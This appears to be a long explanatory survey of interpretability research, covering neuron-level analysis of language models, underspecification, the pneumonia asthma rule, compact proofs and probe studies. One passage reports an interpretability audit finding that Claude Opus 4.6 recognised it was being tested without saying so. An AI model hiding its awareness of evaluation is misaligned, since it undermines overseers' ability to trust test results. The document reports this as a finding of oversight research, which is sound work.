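4. Give the same inputs to similar readers who have not seen the explanation. For a post-hoc method, also apply it to a randomly initialised network, to check that it does not produce equally convincing explanations there.
5. Compare the scores, and allow for chance.

Suppose nurses with an explanation correctly predict the model's output in 80 of 100 cases, and nurses without it do so in 70. Both groups beat the 50 expected from guessing, partly because nurses and the model both recognise very sick patients. The explanation seems to have added only 10 points. If the predictions are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 6 points, so the difference could easily be due to luck. With 400 predictions in each group, the standard error would fall to about 3 points, and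 the same difference would be convincing.

A good score applies to readers and inputs like those in the test. Nurses who can predict the model's output for ordinary patients may be unable to predict it for patients with a rare disease. Testing whether readers notice a model's mistakes requires a different experiment, because someone can predict an output perfectly without realising that it is wrong.

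### Reading large language models at the end of 2026

Researchers can now describe what most individual neurons do in several large language models, but they cannot fully explain how such a model reaches an answer. A neuron here is a unit that computes one number and passes it on. Google's largest Gemma 3 model, which is open, has more than a million of them.

Interpreting individual neurons looked much less promising three years ago. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons responded to mixtures of apparently unrelated inputs. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained additional models to separate the concepts, and studied those models instead of the original network.

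Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that researchers misread the evidence for superposition. A famous neuron in InceptionV1, an early image network, responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both. Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer had seemed easy to interpret. When the design was given ordinary improvements, but the size and training data stayed the same, Cammarata judged 99 to 100% of them easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also largely readable, and the smaller ones had neurons for broader concepts, such as one for many kinds of car.

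Cammarata counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron's output separately in the language model Qwen3-32B. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of these sides have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable. The new estimates come from preliminary audits and depend on what someone counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

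A neuron's function can be clearer from what it adds to the output than from what activates it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that responds to text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and to text about the Gospels, which include the Gospel of John. In both cases it adds the name John to the output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

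These descriptions are good enough for some practical work. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by reading what activated them and what they added, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) scored predictions much as described above. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a language model used it to predict when the neuron would fire. Its predictions were 95% accurate when the alternative was random text, but this is an easy contrast because random text rarely mentions the neuron's topic. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off, then replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This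 repaired 73% of the repairable damage. An AI model read the descriptions in both tests, so the results don't show how well a person would predict from them.

Even when we know what each neuron does, a calculation can involve too many neurons for a person to follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, reports how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if their prediction loss may rise by at most 2.9%. The largest Gemma 3 model needed a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest (21.5% compared with 37.9%), but many more of them (about 286,000 compared with 14,000). At one second per neuron, going through the largest model's calculation for a single token would take 79 hours. A narrow question, such as where the model gets a particular name, may involve far fewer neurons.

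Some researchers think the recent optimism is premature. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Hilton's figure does not necessarily contradict Cammarata's 90%, because people could know the main function of nearly every neuron and still understand very little about how hundreds of thousands of them combine to produce an answer.

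The largest teams have turned to more limited goals. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's team has shifted its priority from the long-term aim of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks to work that could improve safety within 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less from reading their output. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind.

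One newer method translates a model's internal activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together. One turns the numbers at some point inside a network into a written description, and the other tries to recover the numbers from that description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model had recognised that it was being tested but did not say so. The team supported these findings with other methods.

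That support matters because the training rewards only recovering the numbers and does not directly reward descriptions that are faithful or easy to interpret. The second model could in principle rely on details of the wording that mean something else to a human reader.

Much of a model's processing may also be hard to put into words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found that a model can report a small set of its internal representations and use them flexibly in reasoning, while a much larger amount of its processing is automatic. An auditor who reads only the reportable part could miss an automatic process that affects the answer.

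## How reading a model adds evidence when the data source is unknown

A hospital needs to know how a model will do next year on its own wards, where the data-generating process may differ from the one behind the test data in ways that nobody has noticed. It can help to find out what the model relies on, because some patterns are more likely than others to hold in a new place. The argument has five steps:

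1. A held-out test measures how well a model predicts new cases from the process that produced the test data.
2. If nobody understands that process, nobody can tell from the score alone whether the patterns behind it will hold where people use the model.
3. A good fit does not reveal the process, because many different models can fit the same data about equally well (the Rashomon effect).
4. Models with equal test scores may rely on different patterns, and will then behave differently when some of those patterns break.
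5. Finding out which patterns a model relies on, and comparing them with independent knowledge of the subject, therefore adds evidence that the test score cannot provide.

Step 2 has an exception, because people can sometimes be sure that new cases will come from the same process without understanding that process. If a museum has 50,000 photographs to sort and tests a model on a random 1,000 of them, the score applies to the rest regardless of how the model works. The argument matters when the new cases come from somewhere else or do not exist yet.

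Step 5 works only if the reading is correct and the reader knows something about the subject that did not come from the same data.

### What a good fit leaves open

Step 3 is an old complaint about statistics. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, warned that conclusions from a fitted model are "about the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism". He described a study that fitted a linear regression to university salaries and found a statistically significant coefficient for gender. People accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination, although nobody had checked whether a linear formula could have produced the salaries.

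The usual checks might not have helped. Breiman simulated data with seven inputs and a controlled amount of curvature, and standard tests did not reject a linear model until the curvature was extreme. So two statisticians could each fit a model that passed every check and still reach different conclusions about nature.

Breiman's remedy was to judge models by their accuracy on test data. This exposes many bad models, but two models can tie. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, point out that equally accurate models may disagree about particular people, or may agree on every available case but reach their predictions in different ways. They cite two credit models that made identical predictions, one apparently based on gender and the other on income and tax payments. Such models must differ on some possible input, but testing them on the available data won't show the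 difference if the data contain no such input.

### A sign and its proxy

Suppose a skin clinic collects photographs of lesions. An irregular border is a true sign of disease, and judging by the border gives the right diagnosis 90% of the time. Staff draw an ink mark beside every lesion with an irregular border and beside no others. One model diagnoses from the border and another from the ink. Both score 90% on test photographs from the clinic, however many are used.

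At a second clinic, staff use ink for other reasons, so the mark agrees with the border only half the time. The border model still scores 90%. The ink model is right in 90% of the cases where the mark and the border agree and 10% of the cases where they disagree, which averages 50%. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) mentions a real network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied strongly on surgeons' ink marks.

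Now suppose the second clinic receives one of these models, with even odds of either. Its expected accuracy there is 70%, halfway between 90% and 50%. Someone then inspects the model with a method that detects ink use 95% of the time when it is present and raises a false alarm 10% of the time when it is absent. If the inspection finds no ink use, there are two possible explanations:

- The model uses the ink and the inspection missed it: 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025.
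- The model uses the border and the inspection was right: 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.45.

The chance that the model uses the ink is now 0.025/0.475, or about 5%.

| Result of inspection | Chance that the model uses the ink | Expected accuracy at the second clinic |
|---|---|---|
| No inspection | 50% | 70% |
| No ink use found | 5% | 88% |
| Ink use found | 90% | 54% |

The inspection can improve the clinic's decision even though it does not improve the model. Suppose the clinic has an older method that is right 75% of the time. Without an inspection, it should keep that method, since the model's expected accuracy is only 70%. If it inspects the model and adopts it only when the inspection finds no ink use, the clinic's expected accuracy rises to about 81%.

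If an inspection method gives the result "no ink use" equally often for both models, the odds stay even and the expected accuracy stays at 70%, however detailed and convincing the report is. The starting odds also matter, and they cannot be estimated from the first clinic's test data. If the chance of ink use was 90% before the inspection, a good inspection that finds none lowers it only to a third, and the expected accuracy is 77%.

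The reader also needs to know that ink does not cause disease. Someone who knew nothing about skin could correctly find that the model used the ink without knowing whether that was a problem.

The clinic could also tell the two models apart without reading them. It could erase the ink from some photographs and see whether the predictions change, or try the model on local cases where the ink and the border disagree. Starting from even odds, a single correct answer on such a case makes the border model nine times as likely as the ink model. These tests are often easier than reading a model, but someone has to suspect the ink first, whereas reading can reveal a pattern that nobody had thought to test.

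### Models that differ only by chance

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models with about the same held-out performance. To test for this, they trained the same kind of model repeatedly, varying only small details, usually the random seed, which sets arbitrary choices such as the starting weights. They then compared the resulting models on ordinary test data and under changed conditions.

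*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports a similar experiment with six speech-recognition models. The table compares its results with two from D'Amour and colleagues.

| Task | Copies | Ordinary test | Changed conditions or other behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs | 50 | Accuracy averages 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points | On heavily pixelated photographs, accuracy averages 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points |
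| Working out whom a pronoun refers to | 100 | Accuracy from 96.0% to 96.5% | Correlation between the model's gender associations for jobs and the real share of women in them runs from 0.26 to 0.51 |
| Recognising speech | 6 | Word error rates within 0.04 points of each other | On a different collection of recordings, word error rates spread over 8.57 points |

The standard test score was also a poor predictor of which copy would do best on other data. For the photographs, D'Amour and colleagues found no clear correlation between accuracy on the standard test and accuracy on any of the corrupted versions they examined. Choosing the copy with the highest test score would not reliably have produced one that did well on pixelated photographs.

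Medical models showed the same problem. Ten copies of a network for detecting eye disease varied more on images from a new type of camera than on the standard test. Two of them were almost equally well calibrated on images from the four familiar cameras, but their calibration clearly differed on images from the new one. Only 287 images came from the new camera, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

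In another case, a network predicted kidney injury from hospital records. Blood test results depend mainly on the patient's body, but hospital routine partly determines when the tests are done. Most patients have the test in the morning, and those who need closer watching have extra tests. A model that relies on the timing may therefore fail in a hospital with a different routine. D'Amour and colleagues altered the recorded times to measure this reliance and found evidence of underspecification, as in their other applications.

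These experiments are strong evidence for step 4 but weaker evidence for step 5, because the researchers found the differences by testing the models under new conditions, not by reading the models.

A simpler example from the same work shows how reading can help. In a standard model of an epidemic, β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and *D* is the average number of days that a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/*D* per day, and the data reveal only this difference. Two settings can fit the same early growth of 10% a day:

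| β | *D* | Early growth rate | Share of people infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 days | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 | 15% |
| 0.6 | 2 days | 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 | 1.5% |

The forecasts differ by a factor of ten, and no test on the early data can distinguish between them. But reading the two models shows that they use different values for how long people stay infectious, which doctors can check by studying patients. D'Amour and colleagues note that epidemiologists use outside information of this kind to constrain their forecasts.

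Reading helps much less without such knowledge. The team also built 1,000 linear models that predict pressure inside the eye from genetic variants. Many variants often occur together in groups, and each model used a different selection from the same groups. The models did about equally well on British test data, but their performance varied widely on people the study classed as non-British. Anyone can read a linear model's list of variants, but the list does not show which variants affect eye pressure and which only tend to occur alongside those that do, so it helps little in choosing a model for the new population.

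Later studies draw practical consequences from underspecification. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) points out that two copies of a medical-imaging model can differ significantly because they were trained with different seeds, so showing that one kind of model is better than another takes stronger evidence than usual. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) describes a method by Hinns and colleagues that compares explanations of models from the same training procedure. If the models' scores agree but their explanations differ, the data probably do not determine what the models rely on.

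### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. They wanted to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But the team decided the networks were too risky to use on patients, as Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*.

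Another method in the project produced readable rules. According to one of them, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked very well. If hospitals had used the rule to decide whom to send home, they would have withheld the intensive care that had lowered these patients' risk.

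A held-out test on the same records could not have exposed the danger, because the test patients had received the same care. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 25% die without it. A model that predicts 5% for them is accurate on every test set from these hospitals. If the hospitals start sending asthmatic patients home because of their low scores, their death rate rises to 25%. Raising the model's prediction to 25% beforehand would have been safer but would have worsened its test score.

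D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this kind of failure from underspecification. The asthma pattern improves predictions on the records, so any accurate model would tend to learn it, as logistic regression did. Training more copies with different seeds would therefore not have exposed the failure.

The team assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, and knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without that input. But they could not tell what other patterns of this kind the networks had learned, so they chose logistic regression, where they could change the weight on asthma.

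In 2015, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which had 14,199 patients, and fitted a generalised additive model with some terms for pairs of inputs. Its AUROC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for random forests and 0.843 for logistic regression. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The team suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds that the researchers believe the old networks had learned similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease. Nobody had noticed because the rule-based method had produced no rules about them.

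The curves also showed that the dataset contained no heart rates between 40 and 120, apparently because whoever prepared it had treated these as normal and entered them as zero. The entry was zero for 91% of patients. A hospital that entered a normal heart rate of 70 would therefore give the model a value in a range its training data didn't cover.

Whether a pattern is a mistake depends on what the model is used for. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) argues that the unrepaired model is correct for insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care, and under that care patients with asthma do have a lower risk.

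This case is good evidence that reading a model can uncover a dangerous pattern that ordinary testing would miss. It does not show how common such patterns are, and nobody knows how much harm the networks would have done, because nobody used them on patients. Someone could also have found the problem without a model by asking how the hospitals had treated asthmatic patients, but reading the rule gave people a reason to ask.

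### Manhole fires in New York

Reading a model can also help improve the data behind it. In Rudin's work on manhole fires, the data included notes typed by dispatchers and records of underground equipment going back to the 1880s. Logistic regression predicted as well as boosting, and her team could show a logistic regression to the power company's engineers. The engineers' comments helped the team find faults in the data and define the problem better. Rudin writes that interpretability therefore led to greater accuracy overall.

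This is her own recollection, and she gives no figure for the improvement. Her account is still plausible, because the engineers knew things about the equipment that were not in the records. A test set with the same faults as the training data would not have revealed them.

Rudin does not think a readable model reveals the process behind the data. Because of the Rashomon effect, she recommends studying causes with methods designed for that instead of inferring them from a single model. Her engineers used the models more modestly, to notice where the models or the data conflicted with what they knew.

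### When understanding shortens a proof

The strictest version of the argument requires an account of how a model works to yield a mathematical guarantee about its performance. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* with 151 small transformers, each of which had to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63.

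There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists of four numbers. One way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on all of them. This requires no understanding of how the network works, but it takes a lot of computation and quickly becomes impossible for larger problems. The team therefore worked out how the networks found the answer. A network gives each number a weight, called attention, and copies the number with the most weight to the output. The weight grows by a factor of about 3.4 with each step up in size, so the largest number usually gets most of the weight.

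Part of this account allows a much shorter proof. The contributions of the four numbers combine as a weighted average, so if the network is right on certain lists with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the full list. For the list 7, 31, 50, 20, it is enough to check lists made from 50, 20 and either 7 or 31.

A still shorter proof uses the fact that attention grows with the size of the number. Numbers far below the largest get very little weight, so the proof can use a single worst-case bound for their combined effect.

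| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy, averaged over the networks |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 2⁴⁷, about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only simpler lists | 2²⁵, about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the smaller numbers | 2²¹, about 2 million | 70.2% |

The networks are equally accurate in all three rows. The guarantee gets weaker because a shorter proof leaves out more detail and has to assume the worst case for whatever it leaves out. This also makes the method a strict test of an explanation. The proof counts every departure from the explanation against the network, so a false explanation cannot produce a strong guarantee, even if it convinces a reader. Gross and colleagues found that proofs of about the same length tended to give better guarantees when a network more closely matched their simplified description of its attention.

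*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general principle that a good explanation should let us prove a stronger guarantee with the same computation, or the same guarantee with less. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used this principle to compare rival explanations of networks trained on a type of abstract algebra. The new explanation gave shorter proofs of stronger guarantees than earlier ones did, which is better evidence for it than whether a reader finds it plausible.

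Researchers have not applied the method to large models. A network contains many small irregularities that seem to have no simple description, and a proof must allow for the worst way they could combine. When Gross and colleagues simplified several parts of a network separately, the worst-case errors multiplied until the guarantee was useless, although the actual errors were small. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies another obstacle, which is that researchers have had to write these proofs by hand.

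The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, is trying to avoid worst-case assumptions by calculating estimates instead of writing proofs. Its paper *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets the goal of using a network's structure to predict its outputs more accurately than running it on random inputs would. The group has since managed this for wide networks with random weights. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the group's method sometimes estimated the chance of a rare output to within 30%, even when the output was a hundred times too rare to be likely to appear in a random sample that took similar compute. The group has not yet extended the method to trained networks.

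Even a perfect proof would not remove the problem of an unknown data source. The accuracy figures in the table are calculated as if every list of numbers were equally likely, and nobody can write down the corresponding probabilities for patients on a ward. But unlike a test score, a proof that a network is right on a particular set of inputs holds however often those inputs occur in use.

### Is a good record enough?

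People often trust things they do not understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons treating breast cancer long removed far more tissue than necessary, believing this would stop the cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that smaller operations worked as well. Some critics conclude that a model with a good record needs no explanation, and that patients will suffer if hospitals choose readable models over more accurate ones. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, report that critics have called this preference a "lethal prejudice".

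Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, give a philosophical defence of a similar view for computer simulations. No person can check every step of a large simulation. They argue that scientists can still be justified in believing its results if the simulation is a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They name four sources of evidence for reliability:

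- verification and validation, which check the program against its mathematical model and its results against measurements;
- robustness analysis, which looks for results that different models share;
- a record of past successes and failures;
- expert knowledge.

*Beyond transparency* (2025) extends this view to algorithms in general, basing trust on evidence from outside the algorithm rather than on its internal workings.

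The weak point is the step from the record to the next case. Durán and Formanek say that a process that is reliable in one situation will very likely be reliable in a similar one, other things being equal. The ink model has an excellent record at the first clinic, and the second clinic may look similar in every way its managers would think to check. But whether it is similar enough depends on which the model uses, the ink or the border, so people may have to learn something about the model before they can apply its record.

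Two of the other sources are also weaker for a model learned from data. Scientists can verify a weather simulation against the equations it was written to implement, but the pneumonia networks had no such equations. Robustness analysis would have been misleading in that case, because the readable rules, the logistic regression and the later additive model all treated asthma as lowering the risk. They agreed because they came from records of the same medical practice. Agreement is stronger evidence when the models rest on different assumptions and different data.

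Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge a rather weak source on its own, but it exposed the asthma problem once people could read the rule. They also require scientists to give reasons to think a method is reliable, so on their view reading a model can be one source of evidence among several. Their view conflicts only with the claim that nobody may trust a model without reading it, which is too strong, as the example of aspirin shows.

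But aspirin's record came from giving it to patients and seeing what happened. The equivalent for a pneumonia model would be a trial in which hospitals follow its advice for some randomly chosen patients and not for others. Such a trial could have exposed the asthma problem without anyone reading the model, but only through the deaths of patients the model had sent home. The researchers in the 1990s were considering a trial, and they kept the neural networks out of it because of this risk. Reading a model is most valuable before anyone has a record of what happens when people act on its predictions. It adds much less after a successful trial in the place where the model will be used, at least until the patients or their treatment change.

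Hatherley and colleagues also defend interpretable systems because clinicians may prefer them to more accurate black boxes. This is a reason to build them, since a model can help patients only if it is used, but it is not evidence that their predictions are right. It also matters whether a model acts alone, because a doctor who sees a low risk score for a patient with severe asthma can ignore it. Blackman, who reviewed the debate in 2025, found the case against autonomous black boxes compelling, but not the case against every medical system that lacks an explanation.

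People who read a model compare it with existing knowledge, which may itself be wrong, as the history of breast surgery shows. A doctor might remove a pattern that looks absurd but is true and useful. When Caruana and colleagues had suspicions about chest pain and lung disease, they sensibly proposed finding out how hospitals had treated those patients before anyone changed the model.

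## How to test whether an interpretation deserves confidence

Interpreting a model adds evidence only if the interpretation is correct. A model that predicts well may still misrepresent the process behind the data. An explanation may miss a serious flaw or point to one that does not exist, and a reader may understand a model yet overlook its mistakes. Researchers have studied these failures in experiments where they knew the right answer, and the results suggest how to check an interpretation when the right answer is unknown.

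### Good predictions from a wrong picture

Scientists often fit a flexible model, keep the version that predicts validation data best, and treat its features as discoveries about nature. Genkin and Engel tested this practice on simulated data in *Moving beyond generalization to accurate interpretation of flexible models* (2020). They generated the electrical pulses, or spikes, of a neuron whose firing rate depends on a hidden state. The state drifts at random over a landscape and tends to settle in its valleys. The fitted model could learn a landscape of almost any shape, which a reader could interpret by looking at its valleys.

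During training, the fitted landscape first came close to the true one, then developed false features that matched chance patterns in the spikes. The validation score improved quickly, then stayed almost flat while these features appeared. The model with the best validation score had the right landscape for some simulated datasets and a wrong one for others.

This can happen because validation data contain noise too. Suppose an outcome has noise of variance 1, and one model predicts it as well as possible. A second model adds an irrelevant input of variance 1 with a coefficient of 0.05, which raises its expected squared error by only 0.0025. On 1,000 validation cases, the measured difference in error has a standard error of about 0.0032, so the second model scores better about one time in five. With 10,000 cases, it scores better less than 1% of the time. Gradient descent makes the choice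 harder because it produces a long series of nearly equal models instead of two.

Genkin and Engel's remedy relies on the fact that true features recur in new data while chance patterns do not:

1. Split the data in half and train a separate series of models on each half.
2. Measure each model's complexity by how far the movements it predicts differ from aimless drifting on a flat landscape.
3. Compare models of equal complexity from the two halves. Comparing them by training step would not work, because the same feature can appear at different steps on different data.
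4. Keep the most complex pair that still agree.

In the simulations, this procedure found landscapes close to the true ones. Genkin and Engel also applied it to recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys, where neurons alternate between vigorous and faint firing. The procedure found similar landscapes with two valleys in both halves of the data, which suggests that the neurons switch between two states. The models with the best validation scores differed between the halves.

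Researchers still have to decide how much disagreement to allow between models fitted to two halves of the data. Genkin, Shenoy and colleagues (2025), in *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex*, set the limit using simulated data, then studied monkeys deciding which colour dominated a chequerboard. Of 246 fits to single neurons and groups of neurons, 208 gave a usable model, 35 gave one that seemed too simple, and three gave an overfitted one. The overfitted models agreed between halves and had similar scores on training and validation data, so neither check revealed the error. Comparing the models with the monkeys' behaviour revealed it, because the models implied reaction times of about 10 milliseconds and the monkeys took about 500.

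Agreement between halves cannot reveal an error that affects all the data, such as the asthma rule in the pneumonia records.

An analyst still needs to check that an interpretation is stable even when the model predicts well. *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025) compared the stability of interpretations across many methods and datasets. On a given dataset, the more accurate methods did not generally give more stable interpretations.

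### Flaws that explanations miss

The best way to test whether an explanation method can detect a flaw is to deliberately train a model with that flaw. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to estimate age groups from X-rays of hands. For some networks, they added a hospital tag to every training image of a child before puberty. For others, they gave the images in one class a striped pattern or a blurred background.

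To confirm that a network relied on a planted signal, the team added the signal to images that the network had placed in other classes. They called the network flawed if more than 85% of these images then moved to the class linked to the signal, and sound if, for every signal and class, fewer than 10% moved.

"Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation" tested three kinds of explanation on networks that wrongly relied on signals such as a tag in the image or a blurred background: maps that highlight the parts of an image that matter most, scores for how much a network relies on a concept the user names, and lists of the most influential training images. The maps usually highlighted the tag when the image contained it, and the concept scores detected the tag when someone tested for it. Both struggled with the blurred background, even when the user knew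 about it. When nobody knew what to look for, no method conclusively revealed the flaw.

The maps also highlighted the tag for sound networks, which did not use it. Each map was scored on its similarity to one that highlights only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. On the hand X-rays, four types of map averaged between 0.65 and 0.81 for flawed networks and between 0.46 and 0.61 for sound ones. For networks that recognised dog breeds, the two ranges overlapped. A highlighted tag is therefore only weak evidence that the network relies on it.

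Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend using a dog-breed model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a model before. The team warned some participants about possible false signals. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
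| Highlighted image | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Highlighted images and concept scores made people more doubtful of the flawed model, but without a warning the median rating never fell below the midpoint. People clearly rejected the model only when they saw both a warning and the concept scores.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some of these methods may detect unknown flaws after all. It proposes a measure that works for every type of explanation, so researchers can compare methods directly. But a difference that a statistical measure detects may be too subtle for a person to notice, especially without a sound version of the model to compare it with.

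### Readers misled by clarity

Even a completely transparent model can lead people to miss its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people in total estimated apartment prices with help from a linear regression. Some saw its coefficients and others saw only its predictions. In the first three experiments, the model used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Both versions gave the same prediction for nearly every apartment, so differences in people's answers came from how the team presented the model.

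In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those shown the coefficients of the two-input model were best at guessing what it would predict. However, they followed its predictions no more closely than people shown the eight-input model as a black box. This mattered because the model was usually more accurate than they were.

The experiment also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the two extra bathrooms raised its prediction by $700,000. People who saw the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who did not. A second experiment, with prices a tenth as high, gave the same result.

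When people in the third experiment estimated every price themselves before seeing the model, transparency no longer made a significant difference to how well they corrected its mistakes. In the fourth, seeing the coefficients made corrections worse again, except when a message pointed out an apartment's unusual combination of rooms. The coefficients probably distracted people from the apartment itself.

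The participants were members of the public working on one task, so doctors using a familiar score might behave differently. The experiments also show a benefit of transparency. The researchers designed the misleading apartment by looking at the coefficients, which showed them where the model would fail, although the same information hindered people estimating a price.

### Readable features on unfamiliar data

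It seems reasonable to expect that a classifier built from meaningful features will cope better with new kinds of data. Researchers have tested this with probes, small classifiers that use a network's internal activity to predict something about its input. An ordinary linear probe uses that activity directly. Another kind first passes it through a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses it as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. People can then label each feature by looking at what activates it.

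*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse-autoencoder probes with ordinary probes on 113 datasets. When data were plentiful, adding sparse-autoencoder probes to a choice of five ordinary methods slightly lowered average performance. They gave no average advantage when data were scarce, when one class was rare or when some labels were wrong. When probes trained on eight tasks were tested on altered data, such as text in another language, ordinary logistic regression generally did better than the sparse-autoencoder probes.

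In a test of detecting the phrase "living room", a feature labelled "mentions of living rooms" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French, where it did not respond to the phrase. The label sounded right and fitted the original data, but a reader who trusted it would have wrongly expected the feature to detect the phrase in French.

The readable features helped the team notice problems in the data. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, one useful feature responded mainly to punctuation. The team found that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. They later reached the same conclusion with an ordinary probe, so the discovery did not depend on the sparse autoencoder.

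In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind similarly found that sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' requests when tested on unfamiliar data. The team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority because of this and parallel work.

The fault may lie in how sparse autoencoders find their features. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used simulations with known concepts to test familiar concepts in new combinations. Linear probes could fail too. A method that had the correct direction for each concept recovered the concepts almost perfectly, but the directions learned by sparse autoencoders were substantially wrong. On this evidence, the readable features failed because they were inaccurate, and better ones might generalise well.

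Readable features already help in some settings. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that sparse-autoencoder features classified unfamiliar images better than the networks' original representations. *Model interpretability enhances domain generalization in the case of textual complexity modeling* compared 120 interpretable statistical models with 166 neural networks at judging how complex a text is, and found that transparent models with interpretable features did best on new kinds of text. Researchers therefore have to test whether readable features help on the task in question, by comparing them with a strong standard method.

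### Patterns that predict without being the cause

An interpretation may also be useful for prediction even if it is wrong about the mechanism. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of brackets. Two rules fitted all the training examples:

- Counting: a string is valid if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones.
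- Nesting: it must also never have closed more brackets than it has opened at any point.

The string ")(" passes the counting rule but fails the other rule. The training data contained no such strings, so every model could reach at least 99% accuracy on ordinary test data with either rule. When the team tested the models on 1,000 strings that separate the rules, 66 models accepted all of them, as the counting rule requires, and 28 rejected at least 90%.

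Li and colleagues tried to predict this behaviour using only ordinary strings. They looked at attention heads, the components that set how much weight a transformer gives to each earlier symbol. Some heads consistently distinguished the positions where too many brackets had closed. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head went on to reject more than half of the new strings, but only 68% of the models that rejected more than half had such a head.

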